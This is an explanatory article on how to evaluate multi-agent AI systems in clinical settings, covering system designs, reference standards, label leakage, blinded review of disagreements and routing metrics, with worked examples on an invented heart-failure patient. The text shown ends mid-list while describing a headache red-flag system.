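# Evaluating multi-agent AI systems in clinical settings and auditing their reasoning

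## What a multi-agent clinical system is and what it leaves to check

A multi-agent clinical system is software that divides a patient's case among several AI agents and merges their findings into one recommendation. An agent is a language model, or a program built around one, that has a role, a set of inputs and often some tools, and works over several steps. A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. One agent may read the doctors' notes, another a heart tracing and another a scan. Hospitals already divide work this way at tumour boards, where radiologists, pathologists, surgeons and oncologists each interpret a cancer patient's results and then agree on a plan.

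In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from 1,106 search records and kept 223 studies. They counted a system as an agent if it did at least one of four things: ran in several steps, with earlier outputs shaping later ones; called outside tools or databases as the case required; kept a memory across steps; or coordinated several roles. A chatbot that answers a medical question in a single pass does none of these, so an evaluator can assess only its answer. A multi-agent system produces much more material before it answers. The central problem in evaluating these systems is whether an outsider can check that material against what clinicians wrote about the patient, and what such a check proves.

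### An invented patient

In this invented example, a 68-year-old man comes to an emergency department after two weeks of breathlessness that gets worse when he lies down. The hospital has his notes, an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) and an echocardiogram (an ultrasound video of the beating heart).

The case goes first to the orchestrator, the supervising agent that decides which other agents work on it, in what order, and what happens to their outputs. It calls three specialist agents, each with one clinical domain or one subtask. All three are also modality-specific agents, because each reads one kind of data:

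- The notes agent returns ten years of high blood pressure, swollen ankles, and the remark that he sleeps on three pillows.
- The ECG agent returns "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm in which the heart's upper chambers quiver instead of contracting.
- The echocardiogram agent returns an ejection fraction of 30%. The main pumping chamber pushes out 30% of its blood with each beat, where a healthy one pushes out more than half.

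These findings are the intermediate evidence. The last step, the synthesis, turns them into one recommendation. The diagnosis is heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, and the plan is to give a diuretic to clear the fluid, start a blood thinner because of the atrial fibrillation, and refer the patient to cardiology.

The run also produces a reasoning trace and an execution log, which are easy to confuse. The trace is the system's own account of how it reached its answer, such as "Breathlessness on lying flat, ankle swelling and an ejection fraction of 30% indicate heart failure; the irregular rhythm probably contributes." The log is the machine record of the run. One line might show that the orchestrator sent a certain recording to version 2.1 of the ECG agent at 14:02, and that the agent returned "atrial fibrillation, 0.81" four seconds later. Ordinary software writes the log as events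 happen, but a language model writes the trace, which can be fluent and wrong like any text from such a model. For example, the trace could cite an echocardiogram that the log shows no agent opened.

### Three designs under one name

Researchers use "multi-agent" for at least three different arrangements, and what there is to check depends on which one a hospital has bought.

In a role-playing design, one language model plays several medical roles, and only its instructions change between them. In *MedAgents*, Tang, Zou and colleagues (2023) had a model name the specialties relevant to a question, answer as an expert in each, and summarise the analyses in a report. Each "expert" then voted on the report and proposed changes if it voted no, for up to five rounds, and a final prompt drew the answer from the agreed text. For the breathless man, a "cardiologist" and a "lung specialist" would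 be the same model working from the same written summary. The design adds several passes over the case and a discussion that someone can read afterwards, but no new information about the patient. A mistake the model makes consistently is likely to turn up in more than one role.

A modality-specific design gives agents their own trained models for particular kinds of data. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses separate ECG and echocardiogram agents. *ATRIA* (2026), a system for writing ECG reports, strictly separates its agents' roles. The orchestrator only routes tasks and tracks the session. An analysis agent calls ECG models already in clinical use, which check for weak pumping, poor filling, a narrowed aortic valve and heart attack, and a report agent writes up the results. The specialist models provide measurements that a language model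 could not get from the notes. An evaluator can also test them like any other diagnostic device and measure their error rates separately.

Some evidence supports leaving exact work to specialised tools. *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?* (2026) reports that when Goodell and colleagues tested agents on clinical calculations, purpose-built calculators reduced wrong answers from 88% to 16% for agents using Meta's LLaMA models and from 64% to 4.8% for those using OpenAI's GPT models. Calculation is a favourable case because, unlike reading an ECG, it has one right answer and a formula. A specialised model can also misread an ECG.

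The remaining arrangement is a pipeline of workers that each take one task. *RESCUE* (2026) screens the records of a large children's hospital for patients who may have a rare disease. Four agents run in a fixed order, each with one goal, and each passes its output to the next. The same underlying software powers all four, so they are specialised by task, not by model. When the result is wrong, an evaluator can work back through the outputs to the step that failed. However, Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) warn in *AI agents in clinical practice* that while a single model may produce one flawed output, errors in a chain of dependent actions can compound before a human steps in. *RESCUE* also turned off tracing to protect patients' privacy, though it cached each patient's results locally. An execution log is itself patient data, and a hospital may have good reasons to limit what it holds.

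Real systems mix these designs. *HeartAgent* (2026), a system for diagnosis in cardiology, uses specialised tools to turn ECGs, echocardiograms and laboratory results into reports, which it gives to four agents. One proposes diagnoses, one looks for explanations outside cardiology, one reviews the proposals and one finds supporting references. An evaluator has to check which model runs each agent and what data the agent receives, because a "cardiology agent" may be a model trained to read ECGs or a language model assigned that role by a sentence in its prompt.

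Multi-agent systems also differ in how they distribute authority. Xu, Li and colleagues distinguish hierarchies, where a manager agent assigns the work and combines the results, from flat groups, whose members debate or vote as equals, with hybrids in between. A hierarchy is easier to coordinate and oversee, but an error by the manager can spoil the whole case. A flat group keeps more points of view under consideration but needs a workable way to reach agreement.

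### Role play and simulated hospitals, 2023 and 2024

Early tests of multi-agent systems in medicine used exam questions. Tang and colleagues, who described *MedAgents* in November 2023 as the first multi-agent framework in medicine, tested it on multiple-choice sets such as MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing examination. With GPT-4, it scored 83.7% on MedQA, against 73.0% for the same model asked directly. In a separate MedQA test, they added the stages one at a time. Asking the model to reason step by step gave 55%. Adding separate analyses by the expert agents raised the score to 62%, the summary report raised it to 65%, and the rounds of voting raised it to 67%. More than half of that gain came from the separate analyses, before the agents had interacted. In another test, removing the least relevant expert improved the score.

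*MDAgents* (2024) classifies each question by complexity, then recruits either a single agent or a group to answer it. A month later, in *Agent Hospital* (2024), Li, Wang and colleagues simulated a whole hospital, with language models playing the patients, 14 doctors and four nurses. Patients fell ill at random, went through triage, consultation and tests, and reported back after treatment. The doctor agents stored their successful cases and drew lessons from their failures. In the simulation, after up to 10,000 patients, they reached 95.6% accuracy in diagnosis and 77.6% in treatment.

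Those figures need careful interpretation because language models wrote the symptoms and test results and also predicted whether the treatment worked. The doctor agents were therefore learning patterns in generated patients. Outside the simulation, they answered 93.06% of the MedQA questions about major respiratory diseases correctly, but this is again an exam result. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey that covers several simulated clinics, states that "success in simulated cases does not establish clinical validity."

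*AgentClinic*, another simulated clinic from 2024, showed that exam scores can be a poor guide to clinical work. Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, whose paper reached journal publication in 2026, turned MedQA exam questions into consultations. The doctor agent under test must gather the details by questioning a patient agent and requesting examinations from a measurement agent, rather than receiving the full case. It has 20 exchanges before it must give a diagnosis, which a moderator agent compares with the correct one. Some models' accuracy fell to less than a tenth of their score on the written questions, and the written score only weakly predicted the interactive one. The eleven models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, so the individual percentages are out of date.

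A doctor agent's score in a simulated clinic depends partly on how the simulation is set up. Halving the number of exchanges cut GPT-4's accuracy from 52% to 25%. Replacing GPT-4 with Mixtral, an open model, as the patient lowered accuracy from 52% to 46%, even though the doctor agent stayed the same.

### Where the systems stand in late 2026

Tsinghua University, whose researchers built Agent Hospital, announced a version for real use in April 2025. It would begin with pilots in general practice, ophthalmology, radiology and respiratory care, according to TechNode's *Tsinghua University launches AI driven hospital to train next gen doctors* (2025). Wei (2026) reported in *Tsinghua's AI healthcare system test bridges hope and caution amid global scrutiny* that by February 2026 it was in extended trials at six Beijing hospitals. One patient there described entering her symptoms and old prescriptions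 at home and receiving a preliminary assessment before her visit.

Microsoft offers developers a ready-made orchestrator for cancer care, with agents for patient history, radiology, pathology, cancer staging, treatment guidelines and report writing. Several leading US cancer centres are exploring it. According to the disclaimer at the end of Microsoft's *Developing next-generation cancer care management with multi-agent orchestration*, the orchestrator is only for research and development, is not for clinical use in its current form, and its performance in diagnosis or treatment has not been established.

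Most of the published evidence is at an early stage. In *Clinical AI agents*, a short narrative review from November, Dinc and Ardic (2026) found promising applications in diagnosis, workflow, patient communication and evidence gathering. Most of the support came from technical validation, proofs of concept and conceptual papers. Technical validation usually means running a system on stored cases with known answers. They found relatively few prospective studies in routine care, where the system works on patients as they arrive, before anyone knows their outcomes. They also list the safety of the system's process, not only of its output, among the unsolved problems.

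Counts from other reviews point the same way. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* (2026) collects three of them:

- Gorenshtein and colleagues found 20 peer-reviewed studies of agents in clinical medicine. None was a prospective trial at several centres, and 65% used synthetic or curated data.
- Collaco and colleagues found seven eligible studies across all of healthcare, one of which involved deployment with real patients.
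- Ode and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of multi-agent systems in healthcare and classed over 60% as proof of concept.

The evidence for commercial products is no stronger. Xu, Ko and Kvedar catalogued 29 agents and graded 20 of them E0, meaning they had no peer-reviewed evaluation. The other nine got E1, for early testing on a bench or in live use. None had reached E2, a prospective study in a clinical workflow, or E3, a randomised or similar trial with outcomes that matter to patients. Many of the 29 are billing, scheduling or note-taking tools, so the count describes clinical agents broadly, not only multi-agent diagnostic systems.

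Randomised trials of generative AI in medicine are feasible. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (2026) found 73 of them, with 24,150 participants in total and a median of 100 per report. There is a shortage of prospective studies of multi-agent systems, and these broader trials make it harder to argue that such studies cannot be done.

### Five things to check

*Not Just One Agent* (2026), a review of medical multi-agent systems, argues that evaluators should validate these systems as auditable workflows, not only as machines that answer questions. In the case of the breathless man, this gives an evaluator five things to examine.

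| What to check | Question for the invented patient | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer | Does he have heart failure? | The discharge diagnosis, or the verdict of an expert panel |
| The routing | Did the orchestrator call the agents this case needed, and should it have called one for lung scans? | The execution log, beside clinicians' judgement of what the case required |
| Each agent's finding | Does the tracing show atrial fibrillation? Is the ejection fraction 30%? | The cardiologist's ECG reading and the echocardiogram report |
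| The exchange between agents | Did each finding reach the synthesis unaltered, and what became of any disagreement? | The messages in the execution log |
| The effect on clinicians | Does the emergency doctor treat him better with the recommendation on screen? | The decisions of doctors who work without it |

Most published scores are based on the final answer, which can hide errors made in reaching it. Suppose a system diagnoses heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, and the evaluator marks the case correct because this matches the discharge diagnosis. The system's ECG agent had reported atrial fibrillation, but a cardiologist who read the same ECG recorded a normal underlying rhythm with frequent premature beats, which also make a pulse irregular. The final diagnosis was still correct because the echocardiogram and the notes were enough to support it.

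The mistake still matters to the patient because the recommendation includes a blood thinner. If he had atrial fibrillation, the drug would lower his risk of a stroke, given his age and heart failure. Without atrial fibrillation, he takes on a risk of bleeding for no such benefit. The mistake also matters for later patients, because the ECG will decide the diagnosis for some of them. An evaluator could mark a thousand diagnoses this way and report high accuracy without learning how often the ECG agent is wrong.

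Comparing each finding with the clinical record (the notes, reports, results, orders and diagnosis codes that clinicians and hospital systems produced) would have caught this error. It would not have shown whether the finding affected the answer. In this case, the diagnosis would probably have been the same if the orchestrator had never called the ECG agent.

### The measures

Seven statistics recur in evaluations of these systems. Suppose the ECG agent reads tracings from 100 patients, and the evaluator scores it against a cardiologist's reading, which is called the reference standard. The cardiologist finds atrial fibrillation in 20 patients. The agent reports it in 16 of those 20 and in 8 of the other 80, for a total of 24.

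Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the agent detects, here 16/20, or 0.80. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the agent correctly clears, here 72/80, or 0.90. The chance that a positive report is right is a separate measure, called precision, and here it is 16/24, or 0.67.

F1 combines precision and sensitivity in one number, their harmonic mean:

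F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent cannot get a high F1 by reporting atrial fibrillation in every patient. F1 does not count the 72 patients whom the agent correctly cleared.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two readers agree beyond what chance would produce. The agent and the cardiologist agree on 16 + 72 = 88 patients, a proportion of 0.88. If each had handed out the same number of positive readings at random, they would have agreed on a positive in 0.24 × 0.20 of cases and on a negative in 0.76 × 0.80, together 0.656. Kappa is the agreement achieved above chance, divided by the most that was available:

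κ = (0.88 − 0.656) / (1 − 0.656) ≈ 0.65

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. An agent that answered "no atrial fibrillation" for all 100 patients would agree with the cardiologist on 80 of them but have a kappa of 0.

The other two measures apply when an agent gives a score instead of a yes or no, and they need no cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two of ten new patients have atrial fibrillation and score 0.9 and 0.4. Of the eight without it, two score 0.6 and 0.5 and the rest score below 0.4. Pairing each patient who has the condition with each who doesn't gives 2 × 8 = 16 pairs. The patient at 0.9 scores higher than all eight patients without the condition, and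 the patient at 0.4 scores higher than six of them, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875. Random scores would give about 0.5.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision as the cut-off moves down to include more of the true cases. Recall is another name for sensitivity. A common estimate of AUPRC averages the precision at each true case in the ranking. The first true case is at the top, where precision is 1/1. The other true case is fourth, where two of the four patients so far have the condition, so precision is 2/4. The average is 0.75.

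The two measures diverge when a condition is rare. Suppose the same two true cases are ranked with 80 patients without atrial fibrillation, 20 of whom score between 0.4 and 0.9. AUROC is still 0.875, because the proportion of pairs in the right order has not changed. But the second true case now ranks 22nd, where precision is 2/22, and the AUPRC drops to about 0.55. For a hospital screening for a rare disease, that drop would mean more false alarms.

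## Choosing the reference standard from records and expert review

Each of these measures compares a system's output with a reference standard, which is taken to be correct. If the standard is wrong, a correct agent loses credit or a mistaken one gains it. A multi-agent system also needs more than one standard, because the breathless man's discharge diagnosis does not establish what his ECG showed.

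### Five sources for the right answer

Evaluators can take the reference answer from diagnosis codes, the discharge diagnosis, findings recorded during care, a fresh review of the chart, or a panel of experts. The cost rises roughly in that order.

An evaluator can use diagnosis codes to label hundreds of thousands of patients with one database query, because hospitals already assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) to each stay, mainly for billing. In MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, trained coders assign the codes at discharge from the signed notes, according to the documentation for its *diagnoses_icd* table. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* lists several kinds of coding error. Coders leave conditions out, code more illness than the patient had, or code a disease that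 the doctors only suspected. Emergency codes may cover only the complaint that brought the patient in. The codes also have no timestamps, so they don't show when clinicians made each diagnosis.

The discharge diagnosis is the treating doctors' conclusion, written in the summary of the stay. Someone has to extract it from free text, and its accuracy depends on the doctors' judgement. In *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) asked four hospital doctors to diagnose 80 patients from the recorded findings. The three German doctors, all still in training, matched the discharge diagnosis in 87.5% of cases on average, and a senior American doctor matched it in 92.5%. Some of the mismatches were probably the four doctors' mistakes. In others, the recorded findings may not support the discharge diagnosis. The percentages don't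 show how many mismatches had each cause.

For specialist agents, the natural standard is a finding recorded during care, such as a laboratory value, a radiologist's report or a cardiologist's ECG reading. Much of the effort goes into matching names. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, mapped 1,054 variants of laboratory test names to 736 standard ones, because naming at their Munich hospital had changed over more than two decades. A report is one reader's opinion and may cover only what the referring doctor asked about.

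In a fresh chart review, clinicians reread the record to answer the evaluator's own question. This suits questions that have no code, such as whether anything in the notes raises concern about a patient's memory. Such reviews are small because clinicians have limited time. In one study of agents running on a hospital's own computers, physicians reviewed 181 cases. A single reviewer can also miss a line in a long record without anyone noticing.

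A panel reduces that risk. Two or more clinicians label each case independently, and another settles their disagreements. This at least doubles the clinician hours needed. Clinicians with similar training can still share a mistake, and whoever settles the disagreements strongly influences the labels. If the panel drops the cases it can't settle, the remaining cases are easier than the hospital's real caseload.

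### Proxy codes, leaks and silence

Evaluators often treat a code as confirming a diagnosis that it doesn't name. A coder who reads "heart failure" in the breathless man's summary may assign the code for unspecified heart failure. That code supports the final diagnosis but not the reduced ejection fraction, so an evaluator who counts it as confirming both credits the echocardiogram agent with a finding that nobody checked.

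The labels can also cover a different period from the data the agent reads. *MIMIC-IV-ECG-Ext-ICD*, a set of diagnostic labels for ECGs, links each tracing to the discharge codes from the patient's emergency visit or hospital stay. The codes describe the whole stay, whereas a standard ECG covers about ten seconds. A patient whose atrial fibrillation comes and goes may have the code and a normal tracing, and an ECG agent that reads the tracing correctly will then be marked wrong.

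Dementia research has a similar difficulty. *CARE-AD*, a multi-agent system that predicts Alzheimer's disease from notes, had an accuracy of 0.53 ten years before the patient's code-based diagnosis. If doctors recognised a patient's illness late, part of those ten years is a delay in diagnosis rather than advance warning. The dementia labels for Cerebra, another multi-agent system, also came from codes.

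Leakage occurs when an agent's input includes information from after the time it is supposed to answer, and it can inflate the agent's score. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained simple models to predict death in hospital using only the ICD codes from the same stay. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.976, and codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care were among its strongest predictors. Coders finalise ICD codes after discharge, so doctors could not have used them to predict the death. Of 92 published studies that used MIMIC data to predict events within a hospital stay, 37 included ICD codes from that stay as inputs.

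The same problem arises when an agent reads the discharge summary, which states the diagnosis. An order for a diuretic can reveal heart failure almost as clearly. Evaluators can prevent this by setting a cutoff time for each case and giving the agent only what staff had recorded by then. A later note invalidates a test of whether the agent can work out the diagnosis in the emergency department, but the agent should find that note if the task is to find what clinicians have already established.

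Findings that the clinician's notes don't mention are also hard to score. Suppose the ECG agent reports atrial fibrillation and no note mentions the patient's rhythm. The doctor may have seen a normal rhythm and thought it not worth recording, may not have looked at the tracing, or may have seen the fibrillation and failed to record it. An evaluator who treats unmentioned findings as absent will mark the agent wrong in all three cases. It is safer to label findings as present, absent or not recorded, and to have a specialist read the original tracing or scan when the record has no answer. Records are especially likely to omit memory problems. Relatives and caregivers often notice these problems before the patient reports anything, but Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Agentic AI Workflow for Detecting Cognitive Concerns in Real-world Data* that records usually under-document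 these observations.

### MIMIC-IV and the 2,400 abdominal cases

Much of this research relies on MIMIC-IV because qualified researchers can obtain it after training and signing a data agreement. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2008 and 2022. It contains laboratory results, orders, medications and billing codes, with links to separate collections of chest X-rays and notes. To protect privacy, the curators shifted each patient's dates by a random amount but kept the intervals within each record correct, so an evaluator can still enforce a cutoff time. They give the true year only as a three-year range, which makes it hard to test whether a system gets worse as medical practice changes.

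*MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) contains 331,794 discharge summaries and about 2.3 million radiology reports, but no daily progress notes. An evaluator can therefore check an agent's finding against a radiologist's report, but can't compare its reasoning on the second day of a stay with what the doctors thought that day. The data also come from emergency and intensive-care patients at one American hospital, so an evaluator can't use them to judge how a system would perform in general practice or in another language.

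Hager and colleagues built their abdominal benchmark from this database. They selected patients by ICD code, then checked every discharge summary by hand and kept a patient only if the first diagnosis listed was one of four:

- appendicitis, an inflamed appendix (957 patients)
- cholecystitis, an inflamed gallbladder (648)
- pancreatitis, an inflamed pancreas (538)
- diverticulitis, inflamed pouches in the bowel wall (257)

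The codes alone would have misled them about treatment too, because the hospital's table of procedures often omitted operations that the discharge summary described.

To prevent leakage of the diagnosis, they removed patients whose opening history already named the disease, most of whom had come from another hospital with a diagnosis. They kept the findings from each radiology report but cut the conclusions, where the radiologist often gives the diagnosis, and then blanked out any remaining mention of it. Any hints in the opening history are harder to remove, because the history comes from the discharge summary, whose author may have known the outcome and chosen the details accordingly.

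In the main test, the system starts with this history and must ask for the physical examination, blood tests and scans before making a diagnosis. The benchmark therefore tests how a system gathers information as well as its answer, and the recorded results provide a standard for judging intermediate findings. Hager and colleagues tested only versions of Meta's Llama 2, which scored on average 16 to 25 points below the doctors. These models are long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

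Each of the benchmark's 2,400 cases involves one of four diseases, so it can't be used to measure how often a system would wrongly diagnose appendicitis in someone with a kidney stone. Hager and colleagues report accuracy separately for each disease and warn that measures based on false positives could be misleading. They kept only the first result of each repeated blood test, which rules out testing how a system follows a patient who is deteriorating. When a system requests a test that the hospital never did, the software can only reply that the result is unavailable, so the system gets no credit for a good idea that the real doctors didn't have.

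### Five agents reading notes for cognitive concerns

In January 2026, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Boston, published a system of five AI agents that screens clinical notes for signs of cognitive impairment. CLAI's *Building a Digital Clinical Team* (2026), from the research group behind the system, explains that one agent reads the notes and gives a yes or no with its reasons. The other four work on improving that agent's prompt. Two study its mistakes, one the missed patients and the other the false alarms, and two summarisers use their suggestions to revise the prompt. This division of labour differs from that of clinicians in a case conference, to whom the hospital group's statement, *Autonomous AI Agents Developed to Detect Early Signs of Cognitive Decline*, compares the agents.

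The study used 3,338 notes from 200 patients, whom reviewers had labelled from their charts. In the 2025 preprint, an earlier version with six agents, Tian and colleagues split the patients into two groups of 100. The agents refined the prompt on one group, in which half the patients had cognitive concerns. The other group, used for validation, had 33 such patients, which the hospital group describes as real-world conditions.

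On the balanced group, the published system's agents had an F1 of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for prompts refined by a human expert. HealthDay's *AI model can screen for cognitive impairment from clinical notes* (2026) reports that the expert's prompts did better on the validation group, with 0.81 against the agents' 0.74. The agents' sensitivity fell from 91% on the balanced group to 62% on the validation group, where their specificity was 98%.

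CLAI attributes the drop in sensitivity to the change in prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. Prevalence alone cannot explain the drop, because sensitivity is calculated only among patients with the condition. A more likely cause is that the agents had tuned the prompt to the first group's patients, and Tian and colleagues list such overfitting as a remaining problem in the preprint. Exclusions may also have inflated the first result. In the preprint, the final prompt gave no clear answer for 33 of the 100 patients in the balanced group, and Tian and colleagues left them out of the scores, compared with two patients left out in the validation group.

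Prevalence does directly change precision. With a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 98%, about 94% of the patients whom the system flags have a concern if the prevalence is 33%. In a clinic where 5% of patients have one, that falls to about 62%:

precision = 0.62 × 0.05 / (0.62 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 0.62

The labels also limit what anyone can learn about the specialist agent's evidence. The agent judges each note separately, and in the preprint a single "yes" was enough to flag the patient. The reviewers had labelled patients, not notes, so nobody knew which notes contained the concern. An agent could flag the right patient because of the wrong note and still be marked correct. Tian and colleagues found that the lack of note-level labels made it difficult to learn from the missed cases.

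The researchers then asked an independent expert to re-examine cases where the system and the human label disagreed. The expert judged the system's reasoning clinically appropriate for seven (44%) of the 16 patients it had apparently missed. Mass General Brigham reports a figure of 58% for all disagreements but doesn't give the number of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Study* places all 16 missed patients in the validation group, although a sensitivity of 62% among 33 patients would mean only about 13 missed patients.

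The original labels in the seven cases may still have been right. According to Fierce Healthcare, the human reviewers had complete medical records, while the agents had only the notes. If a reviewer found a failed memory test elsewhere in the record, the label would be right about the patient, and the agent's "no" would still be a reasonable reading of its notes. An evaluator who wants to know how well the agent reads needs labels based on the same notes. Labels for testing whether the screening catches patients should draw on everything known about them, and a miss should then count as an error even if the agent read its notes reasonably.

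### How the myeloma experts reached a consensus

Moll and colleagues built a more careful standard for patients with multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer that doctors often treat for years. Their records contained 44,962 documents and over 1.3 million laboratory values from 811 patients at a Munich university hospital. They tested a single agent with several tools.

Before the system was developed, a senior haematologist and four oncologists wrote 48 question templates at three levels of difficulty. The simplest questions, such as whether the patient is taking a certain drug, need only a single record. Others require combining documents from different dates, and the hardest require applying a set of criteria, such as those for a particular cell therapy. The researchers drew five questions for each of 100 patients.

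Two of the four oncologists answered each question without seeing each other's answers or any model's output. They ignored anything dated after a cutoff, preferred the latest statement when documents conflicted, and abstained if the record did not clearly support an answer. They agreed on the answer to 326 of the 500 questions (65.2%), and the haematologist settled another 143. The team dropped the remaining 31, leaving 469 questions. Both oncologists had abstained on nearly all of those dropped.

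Agreement between the oncologists fell as the questions got harder, from a kappa of 0.69 at the simplest level to 0.57 at the hardest. Of the 143 disagreements that the haematologist settled, 39% were only differences in wording, and only 12 were clinically significant, meaning they would have led to different care.

The agent matched the consensus on 80.1% of questions, averaged over ten runs. This figure is not directly comparable with the oncologists' 65.2%, because the agent could get partial credit when an answer was a list, and many of the oncologists' disagreements were only differences in wording. For a fairer comparison, the haematologist sorted the agent's disagreements with the consensus in one run by severity, much as the experts' disagreements had been sorted.

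| Share of the 469 questions | Agent's errors against the consensus | Disagreements between experts |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant | 33 (7.0%) | 12 (2.6%) |
| Clinically insignificant | 24 (5.1%) | 52 (11.1%) |
| Total | 57 (12.2%) | 64 (13.6%) |

The totals are close, but the agent's errors were clinically significant almost three times as often. Comparing the totals also favours the agent somewhat, because two experts disagree when either is wrong. If the experts seldom made the same mistake, one expert's error rate was probably nearer 7%.

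This way of building a standard works equally well for a multi-agent system, because the oncologists finished their answers before the system ran and those answers don't depend on how a system is organised. The same 469 questions could test one model or ten agents. An evaluator would have to add separately labelled questions about each agent's own finding, though the single-record questions already come close to that.

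### Reviewing disagreements without favouring the system

Even this consensus contained mistakes. The haematologist examined all 115 answers on which the agent disagreed with the consensus, and found that the agent was right and the consensus wrong in 11. In another 39, the agent's answer was acceptable or the question was ambiguous. Moll and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that the same haematologist had drafted the questions, settled the experts' disputes and judged the agent's errors, without formal blinding to the system's performance. As a check, an independent oncologist re-classified a sample of 46 answers blind. The two reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.67 across six categories and 0.80 across three levels of severity.

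An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by planning the review before the system runs:

1. Fix the questions, the cutoff times and the categories of error, and collect the clinicians' labels.
2. Run the system and save its outputs, so that nobody can adjust them during the review.
3. Gather every disagreement, add a random sample of agreements, and shuffle them together.
4. Choose a reviewer who had no part in building the system or writing the labels. Have the reviewer answer each question from the record before seeing either answer.
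5. Show both answers in random order, in the same short format. A language model's prose style can reveal which one it wrote.
6. Ask whether each answer is right about the patient and, separately, whether it is reasonable given what the agent could read. Record how serious any error is.
7. Have another clinician repeat a sample of the judgements, and report their agreement.
8. Publish the scores both before and after the corrections.

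The sample of agreements matters because reviewing only disagreements can raise the system's measured accuracy but can't lower it. In the earlier example, the ECG agent and the cardiologist disagreed on 12 of 100 patients, and all 12 counted as errors by the agent. If a reviewer sides with the agent on six of them, its accuracy rises from 88% to 94%. But if the agent and the cardiologist also made the same mistake on four of the 88 patients on whom they agreed, a review of all 100 would find the agent right on 84 of the agreements and six of the disagreements, an accuracy of 90%.

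The reviewer can estimate the number of those shared mistakes from a random sample of the agreements. If the reviewer checks 22 of the 88 agreements and finds one mistake, the best estimate is four in all, which gives the correct accuracy of 90%. But with a sample this small, the true rate could be close to zero or above 20%, so the evaluator should report that range and check more agreements if the result depends on the true rate.

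## Testing how the orchestrator routes and arbitrates

The clinical record seldom contains a right answer for the orchestrator. A cardiologist writes down the breathless man's ejection fraction, but nobody writes down which software agents his case required. An evaluator has to create that standard, and can do so by splitting the orchestrator's work into four decisions:

- Which agents to call. The evaluator compares the calls in the execution log with a list that clinicians drew up beforehand.
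- What to send them. The ECG agent needs the right patient's latest tracing. A message that also asks it to "confirm atrial fibrillation" could bias the reading, so the evaluator can run the agent with and without that sentence.
- When to stop or go back. In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an information-gathering agent requests tests until it writes "done" or has used ten turns. It has stopped too early if the record still holds a result that would change the diagnosis.
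- How to settle disagreement. The evaluator scores the orchestrator's rulings on contested findings alone, because the uncontested ones would swamp them.

### Routing precision and recall

For the first decision, let E be the set of agents that the case needs and A the set that the orchestrator called. Routing precision is the share of calls that the case needed, and routing recall is the share of needed agents that the orchestrator called:

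routing precision = |A ∩ E| / |A|

routing recall = |A ∩ E| / |E|

The breathless man needs three agents, one each for his notes, ECG and echocardiogram. If the orchestrator calls only the first two, precision is 2/2, or 1, and recall is 2/3, or 0.67. In another run, it calls all three and adds an agent for lung scans, which the clinicians thought unnecessary. Precision is then 3/4, or 0.75, and recall is 1. The F1 scores are 0.80 and 0.86, so the two runs look about equally good.

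The two runs have very different consequences for the patient. In the first, the synthesis never receives the ejection fraction. It can still diagnose heart failure from the swollen ankles and breathlessness, but it can't determine whether the heart is pumping weakly, and the choice of drugs depends on that. The measurement stays missing unless the orchestrator detects the gap and goes back for it. The needless call in the second run mostly adds expense and a few seconds of delay, but it also carries some clinical risk, since a lung agent with a specificity of 0.90 will report disease in one in ten patients who don't have it. An evaluator should therefore report precision and recall separately and name the agents that the orchestrator missed.

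*A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) reports both measures. Its 120 test queries needed 277 agent calls. The orchestrator had a precision of 0.979 and a recall of 0.989, or about three missed calls and six unnecessary ones, and it chose exactly the right set of agents for 113 queries. The single agent in the comparison had a recall of only 0.332, but it could cover just one specialty per query, so even perfect choices would have given it a recall of 0.43. The paper notes that these figures measure routing, not response quality.

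The formulas, as *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) applies them to business software, also ignore the order of calls and count each agent once however often the orchestrator calls it. An orchestrator that called the ECG agent five times would score the same as one that called it once. Small test sets also make designs hard to compare. On that paper's failure scenarios, two orchestration designs had average recalls of 28% ± 17 points and 40% ± 13 points, so the test could not establish which was better.

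### Seven agents for headache red flags

Most headaches are harmless, but a secondary headache comes from another condition, such as a bleed, an infection or a tumour, and may need urgent treatment. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrator multi-agent clinical decision support system for secondary headache diagnosis*, built a system to help primary care doctors spot the warning signs, or red flags. From ten clinical guidelines they distilled seven flags and gave each its own agent:

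- thunderclap onset, a severe headache that comes on suddenly
- meningismus, a stiff neck or other signs that the lining of the brain is irritated
- papilledema, a swelling of the optic nerve where it enters the eye
- temporal arteritis, an inflamed artery at the temple
- systemic illness, such as an infection or cancer
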